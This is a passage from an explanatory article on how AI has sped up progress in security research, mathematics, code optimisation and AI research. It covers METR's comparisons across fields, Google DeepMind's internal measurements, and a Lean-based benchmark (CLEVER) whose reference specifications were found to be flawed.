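Most of the extra reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI. Only a small share do for Firefox and Microsoft, so either people don't mention the AI they used or something else also changed, such as how hard people were looking. The rise is generally smaller among more severe flaws. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Attackers often take months to use a flaw, so the second figure may still rise.

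People who hunt for security flaws usually have no formal statement to work from. Anthropic essentially asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a program. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take control of a computer remotely and had a complete, working attack the next morning. So success does extend beyond problems with formal statements. But the results are still easy to check, because one can run an attack to see whether it works.

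METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure their value. In several older lists of open problems, METR found three that people had solved with the help of AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. That count is now out of date, because AI systems have resolved many more famous problems since August.

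METR found no clear acceleration in a third group, attempts to make programs and algorithms more efficient. It followed seven long-running records. One is for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. A language model is credited in only one change to Stockfish, which made it 0.6% faster. Another is for the time taken to train nanoGPT, a small language model. AI is credited in five improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the total.

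This result counts against the view that easy checking is the main cause of the speedup in mathematics. A program can score every attempt at these tasks and, unlike Lean, gives partial credit for small improvements. If easy checking were enough, progress on these tasks should have sped up at least as much as progress in mathematics.

METR suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields: spending on AI, how well the work suits language models, secrecy, and the quality of the data. Secrecy could explain missing improvements in training language models, since companies profit from those, but nobody has much reason to hide a better chess program. Spending seems a more likely explanation. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing security flaws, which is more than anyone is likely to spend on Stockfish.

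The comparison has little data where the two predictions differ most. METR points out that most scientists' work is judged qualitatively by their peers, and that when a field does have a single number to track, checking results is usually easy. Its data therefore come mainly from fields with easy checks. They show that easy checks are not sufficient for rapid progress, but not whether they are necessary.

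### Google DeepMind's own progress

AI research, the field that Patel's forecast concerns most directly, is a mixed case. Engineers can test code and measure a model's score, but choosing which experiment deserves months of computing time takes judgment.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment.

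AI can speed up code-writing a lot while speeding up a research project much less. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project needs 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant code would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results, and better programming shortens those steps much less.

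Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Things may have changed since October, or both accounts could be right, because AI could contribute a great deal to a trend that would otherwise have slowed. The October report is better evidence about the pace, since it rests on a measured index and a count of code changes. It does not support the idea that AI research had already seen a leap like the one in mathematics, though it provides little evidence about the following year.

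### Software with a proof

Software can have exact statements too, if a programmer writes a specification in Lean. Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers:

```lean
def SortSpec (f : List ℤ → List ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

A function `f` meets this specification if its output is in increasing order for every list `l`. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, and an agent could easily prove this. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which one can do by adding `∧ (f l).Perm l` to the last line. Omitting this requirement is the same kind of mistake as misformalising a conjecture.

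In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, an agent reads a description in English, writes its own specification in Lean, and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. The agent then writes the program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original tests, the best systems completed all of these steps for 1 task, with a limit of ten minutes.

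*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer agents on CLEVER, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 of 161 tasks under the benchmark's own rules. Many of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. The paper's audit found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier method that tested specifications automatically had flagged only 18 tasks. Counting only tasks with sound foundations, the best agent succeeded on up to 96.2%.

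Half of the references were wrong, a much higher error rate than people found among the sequence conjectures that AI resolved. One reason may be that a program has to handle every input correctly, including unusual ones. The references tended to require too little, for example by not specifying what a program should do with inputs outside the expected range.

The official score understates how well the agents wrote specifications. Claude wrote a defensible one for 159 of the 161 tasks in at least one run, according to the agents' own judgments, which the researchers also inspected. But a defensible specification may not be equivalent to the reference, and then the agent fails because no proof of equivalence exists. For example, if the English description is "find the largest number in a list", a specification could reasonably require the answer 0 for an empty list or leave that case open.

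Sosso and colleagues tried to help Claude guess which reading of a task the reference used. More detailed instructions raised the number of defensible specifications from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude for several readings of each task it had not yet matched. It wrote 290 candidates for 105 tasks, and only 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, proved equivalent to the reference.

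These are short exercises with clear English descriptions, so the results are weak evidence about large systems, where people often discover what they want only after using an early version. Even so, 13 of the tasks had a sound reference but also allowed a different, equally defensible reading of the description. Greater proving skill would not have helped with those, because the choice between readings is up to whoever wants the program.
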